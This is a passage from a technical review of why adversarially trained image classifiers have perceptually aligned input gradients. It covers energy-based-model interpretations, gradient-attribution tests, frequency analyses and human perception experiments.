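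Srinivas and colleagues found that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks resemble the scores of diffusion models. This is better evidence that the networks learn something about the density of natural images, because a flat density has no gradient that could resemble a score. However, a perceptual similarity measure doesn't test whether the gradient has the right size.

Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless disagree with the original hypothesis about which distribution matters. A density model of a class has to describe everything in its images, including background unrelated to the class. For their MNIST digits with an added letter "A", an accurate class density would fall steeply if the letter changed, since no training image has a different one, but the adversarially trained network was relatively insensitive to the letter. They conclude that aligned gradients reflect the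 distribution of the signal, not the whole image. But they define a network's outputs as class probabilities, and any response to the letter that all the logits share cancels out when these probabilities are computed. The individual logits might therefore have contained a model of the letter that this test couldn't detect.

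## Adversarial training as the training of a generative model

The evidence so far leaves open whether adversarial training improves a classifier's implicit density or merely flattens it. Several researchers have gone further and argued that adversarial training is an approximate way of fitting a density to the training images. If so, robust classifiers may be able to generate images because their training was generative, although nobody intended it to be.

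### Fitting the density on purpose

The argument starts from the joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. A JEM uses a classifier's implicit density, with the energy $E(x, y) = -z_y(x)$ for an image and its label. Adding up the probabilities of all the labels gives the energy of the image alone:

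$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

A lower energy means a higher probability. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies, $L(x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x)$.

Ordinary training controls only this difference. Grathwohl and colleagues also fitted the density of the images, by maximizing $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second has the gradient

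$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta E(x')\right] - \nabla_\theta E(x),$$

where $x'$ is an image drawn from the model's own density. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones. The two effects cancel on average when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones.

Drawing $x'$ is the difficult part. Grathwohl and colleagues used Langevin dynamics and kept a store of 10,000 generated images. For every update they took some images from the store, ran 20 more steps on them and put them back, restarting from random noise 5% of the time. Images therefore went through about 400 steps on average between restarts. Exact Langevin sampling with their step size would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at every step, but they used 0.01, so their sampler mostly moved images toward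 lower energy.

On CIFAR-10 the JEM was 92.9% accurate, against 93.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its images had an Inception Score of 8.76 and an FID of 38.4, though Grathwohl and colleagues computed these scores on only the 10% of images that the classifier was most confident about. Training regularly diverged, and they had to restart it with different settings. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, attributes this to the sampler, which often fails to produce images good enough for the comparison with real ones.

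Grathwohl and colleagues also noticed a resemblance to adversarial training. Both methods follow a gradient to make an image that strongly affects some output of the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that effect.

### Matching the two training loops

An untargeted attack raises the loss $E(x, y) - E(x)$, which favours raising $E(x, y)$ and lowering $E(x)$. JEM's sampler also moves towards lower $E(x)$. The weight update then reduces the loss at the attacked image $x^*$, which favours a lower $E(x^*, y)$ and a higher $E(x^*)$. Raising $E(x^*)$ corresponds to the step in JEM training that raises the energy of the model's own samples.

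| | JEM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Search starts from | Noise or a stored sample | A training image |
| Search moves | Down in $E(x)$ | Down in $E(x)$ and up in $E(x, y)$ |
| Added noise | At every step | At the start only |
| Region searched | All images | A small ball |
| Update raises | $E$ of the sample | $E$ of the attacked image |
| Update lowers | $E$ of the real image, and its energy with the correct label | Energy of the attacked image with the correct label |

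The inner loops of adversarial training and JEM training differ most in how far they search. When Santurkar and colleagues generated images with their CIFAR-10 classifier, they searched up to 60 times as far as its training had. A JEM's samples start as noise, so its training covers the whole route from noise to image.

A less obvious mismatch is that adversarial training depends only on the difference between the energies. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image logits of 3 for the correct class and 1 for the other, and an attack changes them to 2 and 4. The energy $E(x)$ falls from −3.13 to −4.13, so the model assigns the attacked image $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the probability of the original. Suppose we then add a function of the image to both logits, equal to 0 at the original and −3 at the attacked image. The attacked image's logits become −1 and 1, and its energy becomes −1.13,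 which makes it only 0.14 times as probable as the original. The loss at the attacked image is 2.13 in both versions. The loss is also the same at every other image, so the attack would take the same path. Adversarial training therefore can't distinguish these two networks, although they differ in which images they make likely.

### Lowering the energy around real images

Zhu, Ma and colleagues based their explanation on the energy $E(x, y)$. Throughout 50 epochs (passes through the training set) of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they found that the attack raised this energy and the weight update lowered it again. They argue that many such rounds leave a flat region of low energy around the real images. Starting from a seed and repeatedly changing it to lower $E(x, y)$ then tends to lead to realistic images. In an ordinary network, the energy changed sharply around the example image they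 plotted, and the lowest values lay off to one side.

As they point out, an energy-based model gets a smooth energy in the opposite way, by finding low-energy images and raising their energy. Lowering the energy near real images isn't enough to fit a density, because a network could lower it everywhere. Training must also raise it elsewhere, and in adversarial training only the $E(x^*)$ term could do that. But Zhu and colleagues found that the update changed $E(x^*)$ by close to zero, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. This counts against the idea that attacked images serve as the model's samples.

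Zhu and colleagues concluded that $E(x)$ adds noise unrelated to the class, and they got better pictures by following the logit gradient alone. They then tried two changes to training. The first attacked $E(x, y)$ directly instead of the loss. The second, joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), also added Langevin samples like those of a JEM. Ordinary adversarial training gave an FID of 60.90 and an Inception Score of 7.50. The first change alone gave an FID of 56.85, according to a comparison by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. JEAT gave an FID of 38.24 and an Inception Score of 8.80.

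Most of the improvement in FID thus came with the Langevin samples, and it only brought the score to the level of the original JEM. The adversarial part mainly added robustness. JEAT's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 30.55%, five times that of the JEM.

### Attacked images in place of samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, treat the attack as a biased sampler. Their derivation starts from the gradient of the joint log-likelihood:

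$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x, y) = \nabla_\theta z_y(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_k p_k(x')\, \nabla_\theta z_k(x')\Big]$$

They put an attacked image $x^*$ in the place of the sample $x'$, then add and subtract $\nabla_\theta z_y(x^*)$. This splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta z_y(x) - \nabla_\theta z_y(x^*)}_{\text{consistency}} \; + \; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta z_y(x^*) - \sum_k p_k(x^*)\, \nabla_\theta z_k(x^*)}_{\text{contrast}}$$

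The contrast part is exactly the update of adversarial training. Replacing the samples with real images in the same derivation gives ordinary training. On this view, robust classifiers can generate images and ordinary ones can't because only adversarial training compares real images with other images, though only with ones a short distance away.

However, adversarial training leaves out the consistency part, which determines the density of images. Adding the same function of the image to every logit doesn't change the contrast part, where it cancels because every logit is evaluated at $x^*$, but it does change the consistency part, which compares $x^*$ with $x$. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, restores consistency by penalizing differences between the class probabilities at $x$ and $x^*$. But equal probabilities only make the logits equal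 up to a shared constant, so TRADES doesn't determine the density either.

The theory does make a prediction about drawing. The usual targeted attack climbs $z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the second term pushes the picture towards images that the model considers improbable. Dropping that term should help, and reversing its sign might help more. Wang and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 network of Santurkar and colleagues:

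| Quantity to climb | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| $z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| $z_y$ | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| $z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 9.80 | 55.91 |
| $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ alone | 9.65 | 63.34 |

The first three rows follow the predicted order, but their FIDs differ by less than one point. The largest gain apparently came from something else, since Santurkar and colleagues had reported an Inception Score of only 7.5 for a targeted attack on this network. The seeds may also have helped, because Wang and colleagues fitted them to the CIFAR-10 test images.

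They also adversarially trained networks without labels, to recognize altered views of the same photograph, then generated images by spreading a batch of seeds as evenly as possible through the network's feature space. The FID was 36.4 with a ResNet-18 and 40.3 with a ResNet-50, both much better than with the supervised network. Robust networks apparently don't need class labels in training to generate images, although the supervised network's images were generated by a different procedure.

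### What attacks and robust training do to the energy

If the attack is a sampler, it should produce images that are probable under the model. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* found that untargeted attacks produce images that are even more probable than natural ones under an ordinary classifier's implicit density. Mirza and colleagues extended the test to nine attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PGD lowered $E(x)$ drastically, but a targeted attack from AutoAttack raised it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack and Square Attack left it almost unchanged. Whether an attack resembles a sampler therefore depends on the loss it uses, and some attacks fool the network without moving towards high density.

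Mirza and colleagues then compared eight published robust classifiers, with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%. The more robust the classifier, the closer the energy of an attacked image was to that of the original. They conclude that robust training smooths the energy around real images. Late in ordinary adversarial training, the two energies moved apart again, just as accuracy on attacked test images began to fall. With TRADES, they stayed close. However, a flat density would also be smooth, so smoothness alone does not show that a classifier has learned the distribution of images.

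Mirza and colleagues started each generated image from a random combination of the class's principal components, the main ways in which its images vary. They then took small Langevin steps with momentum, so that each step partly continued the one before. An $\ell_2$-robust classifier trained on millions of images from a diffusion model, but with no objective for generation, reached an Inception Score of 8.97 and an FID of 30.74. Starting from a normal distribution fitted to the class's images, as Santurkar and colleagues did, gave a slightly lower Inception Score but a better FID of 27.71.

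The starting point made a much larger difference with an $\ell_\infty$-robust classifier. The FID was 65 when starting from the normal distribution, 97 from the PCA start and 357 from random noise. If a sampler runs for long enough, its output doesn't depend on where it started, so these images are not true samples from the classifier's density. Mirza and colleagues say that the PCA start provides the coarse content and the Langevin steps add the fine detail.

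More robust classifiers didn't always generate better images either. With PCA initialization, the FID was 72 for an $\ell_\infty$-robust classifier with 49% robust accuracy and a worse 97 for one with 71%. Mirza and colleagues suspect that the TRADES-type loss of the newer, more robust classifier makes it worse at generating images. In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), they report that robust classifiers also have difficulty combining image quality with variety.

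### Whether there is a density to sample from

The main objection to the generative interpretation is that adversarial training never samples from the model, and that its loss doesn't require $e^{-E(x)}$ to have a finite integral, as a probability density must. For images the integral is finite anyway because pixel values are bounded, but this doesn't ensure that the model assigns high probability to images like those in the training data.

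One reply to the first half is that JEMs don't sample exactly either, because their sampler adds far too little noise. According to Wang and colleagues, PGD is a competitive replacement for that sampler and makes training more stable. So an approximate search can be good enough, but JEM's search at least covers the region between noise and photographs.

Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise, so the seed contained no features of a car, and changed the image until a network classified it as a car with more than 90% confidence. The ordinary network's images were still unstructured noise. The adversarially trained network's images had some structure but were unrealistic, while the JEM's had recognizable features of cars.

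In a well-fitted model, the energies of generated images should have the same distribution as those of real images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two distributions overlap much more in JEMs than in adversarially trained networks. The energies of attacked images, however, were closest to those of the originals after adversarial training. The average gap between an image and its attacked copy was 1.46, compared with 5.93 in a JEM and 10.18 in an ordinary network. Adversarial training apparently teaches a network to assign similar energies to an image and its close neighbours, but not to assign lower probability to the images it generates than to real ones.

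These objections do not rule out a weaker version of the generative claim. Generating an image of a chosen class by targeted attack requires only the differences between the classes' energies, which cross-entropy does constrain. The seed image can supply much of what all natural images have in common. That would explain why targeted attacks on robust classifiers produce good images from seeds that already have plausible colours and layout, but poor ones from noise.

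### Training one network to classify robustly and generate

If the missing comparison between real and other images matters, adding it to adversarial training should improve generation. Asadulaev and Korst (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, had already reported that combining the two kinds of training made a JEM more stable and robust and improved its images. Jiang and colleagues tested the ingredients separately. Their method has three terms:

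1. Cross-entropy on attacked images, as in adversarial training.
2. A term for the energy gap between each training image and a nearby copy, which an attack has pushed to high energy.
3. The density term of a JEM, with Langevin samples.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 levels per pixel value, one version of the method gave these results:

| Terms | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | FID |
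|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| With the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| With the energy gap and Langevin samples | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

The energy gap hardly affected robustness but greatly improved the FID. Adding the same function to all the logits changes this term but not the cross-entropy, so the term constrains the density in a way that adversarial training can't. The contrast is probably smaller than the first row suggests, because that run collapsed at epoch 41 and Mirza and colleagues got an FID of 72 from an adversarially trained classifier with a better starting point.

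The best version reached 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. The best of the nine adversarial training methods that Jiang and colleagues compared without extra data reached 55.52% robust accuracy. Most of this advantage can't come from the energy terms, however, since their own network with cross-entropy alone already reached 62.96%. Robustness still came with lower image quality. One earlier JEM in their comparison had an FID of 17.38 and 96.03% clean accuracy, but only 29.63% under AutoAttack.

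Training the energy's gradient directly as a score gives far better images. The classifier in *EGC*, which combines an energy-based model with diffusion training, has an FID of 3.30 and 95.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an FID of 6.05 and 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the attack and changes what the network learns from it. It uses adversarial training both for robust classification and in place of JEM's unstable Langevin training. To replace Langevin training, it uses PGD as a sampler to generate images, and the network learns to assign different energies to these images and to real ones. The loss therefore includes a comparison with real images, which ordinary adversarial training lacks.

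## Where the explanations predict different gradients

All of the explanations predict that robust training removes noise from the input gradient, so a clean saliency map is compatible with every one of them. They differ on what remains. Suppose an image has three pixels. The first shows the object and follows a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The second shows the background. It has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes and is independent of the first. The third belongs to a border that has the value 1 in every image. For the class A image $(0.5, 2, 1)$, the explanations predict these gradients, up to a constant factor:

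| Explanation | What the gradient should resemble | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | The image | $(0.5, 2, 1)$ |
| Robust features | The difference between the classes | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| Off-manifold robustness | A direction tangent to the signal manifold | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| Density model | The score of the class | $(0.5, -2, 0)$ |

The class score includes the background pixel because 2 is an unusual value, and lowering it would make the image more typical of class A. It would also make the image equally more typical of class B, so the Bayes-optimal classifier ignores this pixel, and the gradient of its log-probability for A is $(0.54, 0, 0)$. Robust features and off-manifold robustness lead to the same prediction here only because a single pixel carries all the signal. In photographs, the average difference between two classes is one fixed direction, while the directions tangent to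 the signal manifold vary from image to image.

### Pixels without class information

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most informative ones. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient and made two altered datasets. One kept only the top $k$ percent of each image's pixels, and the other kept only the bottom $k$ percent. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the two:

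$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the large gradients fall on the less informative pixels. An existing network might fail on the altered images just because they look unfamiliar, so the test requires training new ones.

Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%. Small fully connected networks with ordinary training had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they mostly did no better than a random ranking. Adversarial training raised the scores on all four datasets, and larger training radii raised them further.

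The negative scores may be related to where ordinary gradients fall in the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of saliency with the logarithm of edge strength at each pixel in 10,000 ImageNet images. The correlation averaged −0.45 for an ordinary transformer and +0.56 for both an adversarially trained one and one trained with a gradient-norm penalty. So the ordinary network's largest gradients tended to lie in flat areas, which usually contain less information about the object than its outline does.

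The DiffROAR results are evidence against resemblance to the image as a full explanation, because a gradient that copied the image would rank pixels by brightness, and bright pixels need not be informative. The results don't distinguish between the other three explanations, which all predict gradients that highlight outlines. Outlines differ between classes, they change when an object moves slightly, and a density model of a class has to describe them.

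Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a fixed pattern of lines, stacked in random order, and only the digit determines the class. Ordinary and robust networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

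This result doesn't count against the density explanation, even though a density model of either class has to include the pattern. The pattern is the same in every image, like the border pixel in the example above, so at an unaltered image the density is already at its peak with respect to the pattern and its score there is zero. A good density model would therefore leave the pattern dark, as would the Bayes-optimal classifier. A better test would change the pattern slightly and check whether the gradient of a single logit restores it. The similar experiment with the letter "A" didn't test this, because Srinivas and colleagues measured class probabilities instead of single logits.

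### Features from other images

Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks' gradients highlight the pattern because the digit appears in that position in other images. They call this feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, these gradients no longer highlighted the pattern.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simpler dataset, where each example has ten blocks and the signal appears in one of the first five. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large in each of the first five blocks, whichever one contains the signal, and zero in the other five.

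An attacker discourages a classifier from summing the blocks, as a small example shows. Suppose each block is a single number, which is 1 or −1 for the signal and 0 otherwise. The sum of the first five numbers always gives the right class, but an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the number furthest from zero still gives the right class under this attack, because the signal keeps a size of at least 0.65 and the others never exceed 0.35. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against this attacker, its gradient highlighted only the position containing the signal.

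The five positions are equally strong features, so dividing features into fragile and robust ones can't explain why the network stops responding to four of them in any image. Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification can explain this, since it leaves a gradient made of patterns that are present in the image. Off-manifold robustness is also consistent with this, because no training image contains two digits.

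The Bayes-optimal classifier fits less well. With faint Gaussian noise on the data, its gradient weights the signal's position only four times as heavily as each of the other four positions, and with strong noise the five weights become nearly equal. This happens because the nearest examples of the other class have their signal in a different position. A robust network's gradient can therefore be more concentrated on the signal than the optimal classifier's, as with the suppressor variables of Wilming and colleagues.

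### Whether the best classifier has good gradients

Two of the explanations seem to disagree about the Bayes-optimal classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove in their trade-off theorem that the most accurate classifier can be easy to fool, whereas Srinivas and colleagues treat the optimal classifier as the standard for good gradients. The two accounts assume different things about the data. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features all contain Gaussian noise, so the data spread out in every direction that matters to the attack, and the class probabilities determine how the best classifier responds in those directions. If the data instead lie on a thin manifold, a classifier can behave in any way off the manifold without losing accuracy.

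In the earlier two-Gaussian example, the most accurate classifier had the gradient $(1, 10)$. Now suppose that the second feature is always 0. The data then lie on a line, and classifiers with gradients $(1, 10)$ and $(1, 0)$ make the same predictions for every example. Adding a little noise to the data makes $(1, 0)$ the better of the two, because the second feature then contains only noise. So the optimal classifier can be robust if the fragile direction carries no information about the class, but not if it does.

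Srinivas and colleagues also add noise to the data, and the amount of noise affects the result. In the original example, strong noise masked a feature that was useful on clean data. For their CIFAR-10 comparison, they used the score at a noise level of 0.5, which they had chosen beforehand because the score looked best there. Their standard is therefore closer to the best classifier for visibly noisy images than to the best one for clean images.

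Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli used distances between neighbouring images to estimate that each CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, in a pixel space of 3,072. The method tends to underestimate dimension, but even a much larger number would leave most directions off the manifold.

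The best classifier can still be fragile when the dimension is low, because the manifolds of two classes can lie very close together. If the second feature in the example were always 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, the data would lie on two parallel lines, and a change of just over 0.1 would alter a perfect classifier's prediction. The mislabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs contain such useful but fragile patterns. An ordinary network's gradient probably mixes sensitivity to these patterns with sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs.

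Salvatore and colleagues also measured how much of pixel space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability until the network was 90% confident. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. Among 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks produced images that varied in far more dimensions than real ones. The generated images looked somewhat meaningful to people only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

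This suggests that even a robust classifier's gradient is a poor guide at inputs far from any photograph, which limits how good its implicit density can be. The evidence is indirect, though, because the search stops as soon as the network assigns the class a high probability. Much of the starting noise can remain at that point, and a high class probability doesn't imply a high density.

### The path to the nearest other class

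In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) tested the prediction about class differences one image at a time. They used the shortest path $\Delta x$ from an image to any possible image of the other class, instead of the average difference between the two classes, and measured alignment as the cosine between this path and the loss gradient.

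They arrived at this measure from the margin. Suppose that one linear function describes the classifier around both an image $x_0$ and an image $x_1$ of the other class, and that it classifies both correctly. Their margins then add up to

$$\rho(x_0) + \rho(x_1) = \frac{|\langle x_1 - x_0,\, g \rangle|}{\|g\|} = \|x_1 - x_0\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the path. The classifier's constant term cancels because the formula involves only the difference between the two scores. This avoids a weakness of the image–gradient alignment $\alpha$, which can change when one adds a constant to every pixel. A large margin can thus be a reason for the gradient to point towards another class, but only if the classifier is linear over the whole distance between the two images.

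For real images, nobody knows the shortest path, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a generator to estimate it. The generator adds a change to the image, and a second network predicts whether the result belongs to the other class. A penalty on the length of the change keeps it short. On two artificial datasets with known paths, the average cosine similarity between the estimates and the correct direction was 0.87 and 0.89.

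They then compared the gradients with the path and the image itself. The datasets were points on two concentric spheres, pictures of large and small squares, handwritten 3s and 5s, and chest X-rays of people with and without a chronic lung disease.

| Dataset | Ordinary, path | Ordinary, image | Adversarial, path | Adversarial, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
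| Squares | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.222 | 0.151 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 0.171 | 0.013 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.023 |

Adversarial training increased the gradient's alignment with both the image and the shortest path on every dataset. The spheres can't separate the two predictions because the shortest path from one sphere to the other runs along the image vector. On the other three datasets, the robust gradient was closer to the path than to the image. The digits show why this is expected. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 are nearly the same, so the path barely changes them, but they make up a large part of the image.

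However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the image. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the black background accounted for most of a digit image's length as a vector, and a gradient confined to the strokes could hardly align with the whole image. The robust gradients weren't very close to the path either, since a cosine of 0.345 means that only 12% of the gradient's squared length lies along it. Closer alignment was possible, as a network trained specifically for it reached 0.678 on the digits. The adversarially trained networks also showed some signs of gradient masking, which could have distorted their gradients.

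The result supports the idea that the gradient points from one class towards another, but more than one explanation predicts this. The denoising formula implies that training on slightly noisy images should also turn the gradient roughly towards nearby images of other classes. The optimal transport loss of Serrurier and colleagues should do the same.

Gradients may still resemble the image itself when training images are scarce. Walker and colleagues compare a network whose gradients are multiples of its training images to a matched filter, which radar engineers use to detect a known signal. The filter multiplies the incoming signal by a template and sums the result, and the best template of a given norm is the signal itself. The comparison only makes sense if the network treats each training image as a separate signal. The resemblance should therefore weaken as the training set gets denser,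 whereas a density model should improve with more data. Measuring how closely gradients resemble the image and the score as the training set grows would distinguish the two explanations.

### Fine grain and low-pass filters

A more modest explanation is that robust training mainly removes fine detail from the gradient, and people recognize what is left. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from low-frequency ones that vary slowly across the picture to high-frequency ones that change from one pixel to the next. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies.

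Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared the perturbations that PGD finds for different CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbations spread across all frequencies for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one they concentrated in the low frequencies, much as natural images do. Yin and colleagues suggest that this may be why robust gradients look meaningful. Feature visualizations of ordinary networks also become more recognizable when researchers make the search favour low frequencies.

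Robust networks seem to depend less on fine detail. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that removing much of an image's high-frequency content barely changed a robust network's accuracy but sharply reduced an ordinary network's. Fine detail can still be useful. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies, which people could hardly see, and it reached about 50% accuracy. Losing fine detail and losing fragile features may therefore often be the same thing.

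Some of the grain comes from the network's design. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the high-frequency content in a ResNet-50's gradients to max-pooling. Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region, so the gradient flows back only through that value's position and forms a checkerboard. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. Explanations based on features or densities cannot account for grain that is present before training.

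Muzellec and colleagues then applied a low-pass filter to ordinary gradients. They scored each map by how quickly adding its highest-ranked pixels to a blank image raises the prediction, and how quickly removing them from the original lowers it. Filtering raised the score of a plain gradient map from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of a SmoothGrad map from 0.23 to 0.37. It hardly affected a second measure of accuracy, which they found favours high-frequency maps. The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient. So the low frequencies of an ordinary gradient contain useful information, and filtering can recover some of it without making the network robust.

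SmoothGrad's large improvement suggests that averaging over noisy copies does something different from filtering the picture. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over perturbations suppresses them. In one dimension, the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, and averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. The resulting amplitude is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so slower and faster fluctuations both contribute less. But these frequencies describe how quickly the network's output varies as the whole image changes, not how grainy the gradient looks, so a gradient can be smooth across the picture and still change completely from one image to the next.

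The strongest evidence against a general shift from high to low frequencies comes from larger images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured the frequencies in the logit gradient of attacked images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the gradient from high frequencies to low ones. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, the ordinary gradient already lay mostly in the low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated it further. Muzellec and colleagues found more high-frequency content in ImageNet gradients than in maps made without gradients, but this comparison is relative, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Ordinary ImageNet gradients look noisy too, so high frequencies probably explain only part of the noise.

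Less grain could still account for some of the evidence about direction. Suppose the noise in an ordinary gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, while the path to the other class contains only low ones. Keeping only the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis would then remove 15/16 of the noise. On the handwritten 3s and 5s, this would raise the ordinary network's cosine from 0.171 to about 0.57, more than adversarial training achieved. On the squares, it would raise the cosine only from 0.026 to 0.10, less than half the robust network's 0.222. Real gradients won't match these assumptions exactly, but the calculation gives a reason to compare robust gradients with filtered ordinary ones before crediting robust training with a better direction.

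BlockMNIST is harder to explain by frequency. The digit and the pattern both consist of lines, so a filter that removes high-frequency noise should not erase one and keep the other. Robust training did affect them differently, so it must have changed which parts of the image the network responds to.

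## Tests against human perception

"Perceptually aligned" describes how gradients look to people, but most of the early evidence came from researchers looking at their own pictures. The user tests described so far mainly asked which of two pictures looked better or more structured, and people can choose a picture that shows nothing recognizable. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, always looked at examples informally before running an experiment. This revealed the largest effects, but they found that natural images vary too much for anyone to predict the results with certainty.

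Researchers have tested two predictions about input gradients. If changing an image along a gradient adds real features of a class, the change should alter what people say they see. If a gradient marks the relevant parts of an image, it should be large in the parts people use to recognize the object.

### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the first prediction. They took photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet and used PGD on a ResNet-50 to move each photograph either away from its own class or towards a chosen one. They showed the pictures for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people recruited online, who picked one of nine labels for each picture. Gaziv and colleagues also used easy trials with a plain circle or triangle to measure how often each person answered carelessly,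 and corrected for this.

They focused on changes with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognize an object under random noise of length 30. A change of length 30, spread evenly, alters each color value by about 20 of 255 levels, so it is visible but leaves most of the photograph intact.

In about 90% of cases, people no longer reported the original class when the changes came from a network adversarially trained with a radius of 3. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the changes targeted a chosen class, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This is strong evidence that robust gradients can produce features people recognize, even when the changes are ten times as large as the training radius.

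As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class, keeping the change within the same size limit. This didn't make people choose the target any more often. Changes that follow the robust gradient therefore affect people far more than equally large changes toward a random photograph of the target class. This is a problem for any explanation in which the gradient follows the shortest path in pixel space to a typical image of the other class, although blending with the nearest such image might have worked better than blending with a random one.

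Networks trained with a radius of 1 were much less effective, while those trained with a radius of 10 were only slightly less effective. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients resemble the score most at an intermediate level of robustness. Networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness also shifted people's answers significantly less than those trained for $\ell_2$ robustness.

People were still harder to mislead than a second robust network of the same design. Misleading them equally often took a change about twice as large.

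The task may also exaggerate how convincing the pictures were. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing. Noise contains no competing object, and someone who must choose one of nine labels may need only a faint hint. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a labelling task with a "Cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses. This objection applies less to the 60% figure for photographs, because people could also choose the original object.

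### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Feather and colleagues tested what networks ignore. They started from random noise and changed its pixels until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph $x$. If $h_k$ is the response of layer $k$, the finished picture is

$$x^* = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; \left\| h_k(x') - h_k(x) \right\|_2.$$

A model metamer is an image made by adjusting noise until a layer of the model responds to it as it does to a given image. The name comes from the term for colours that differ physically but look the same. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two pixels. For the image $(3, 4)$ and the starting noise $(0, -2)$, the procedure ends at $(3, -2)$. The first pixel now matches the image and the second is still noise, so the metamer shows a viewer what the layer has discarded.

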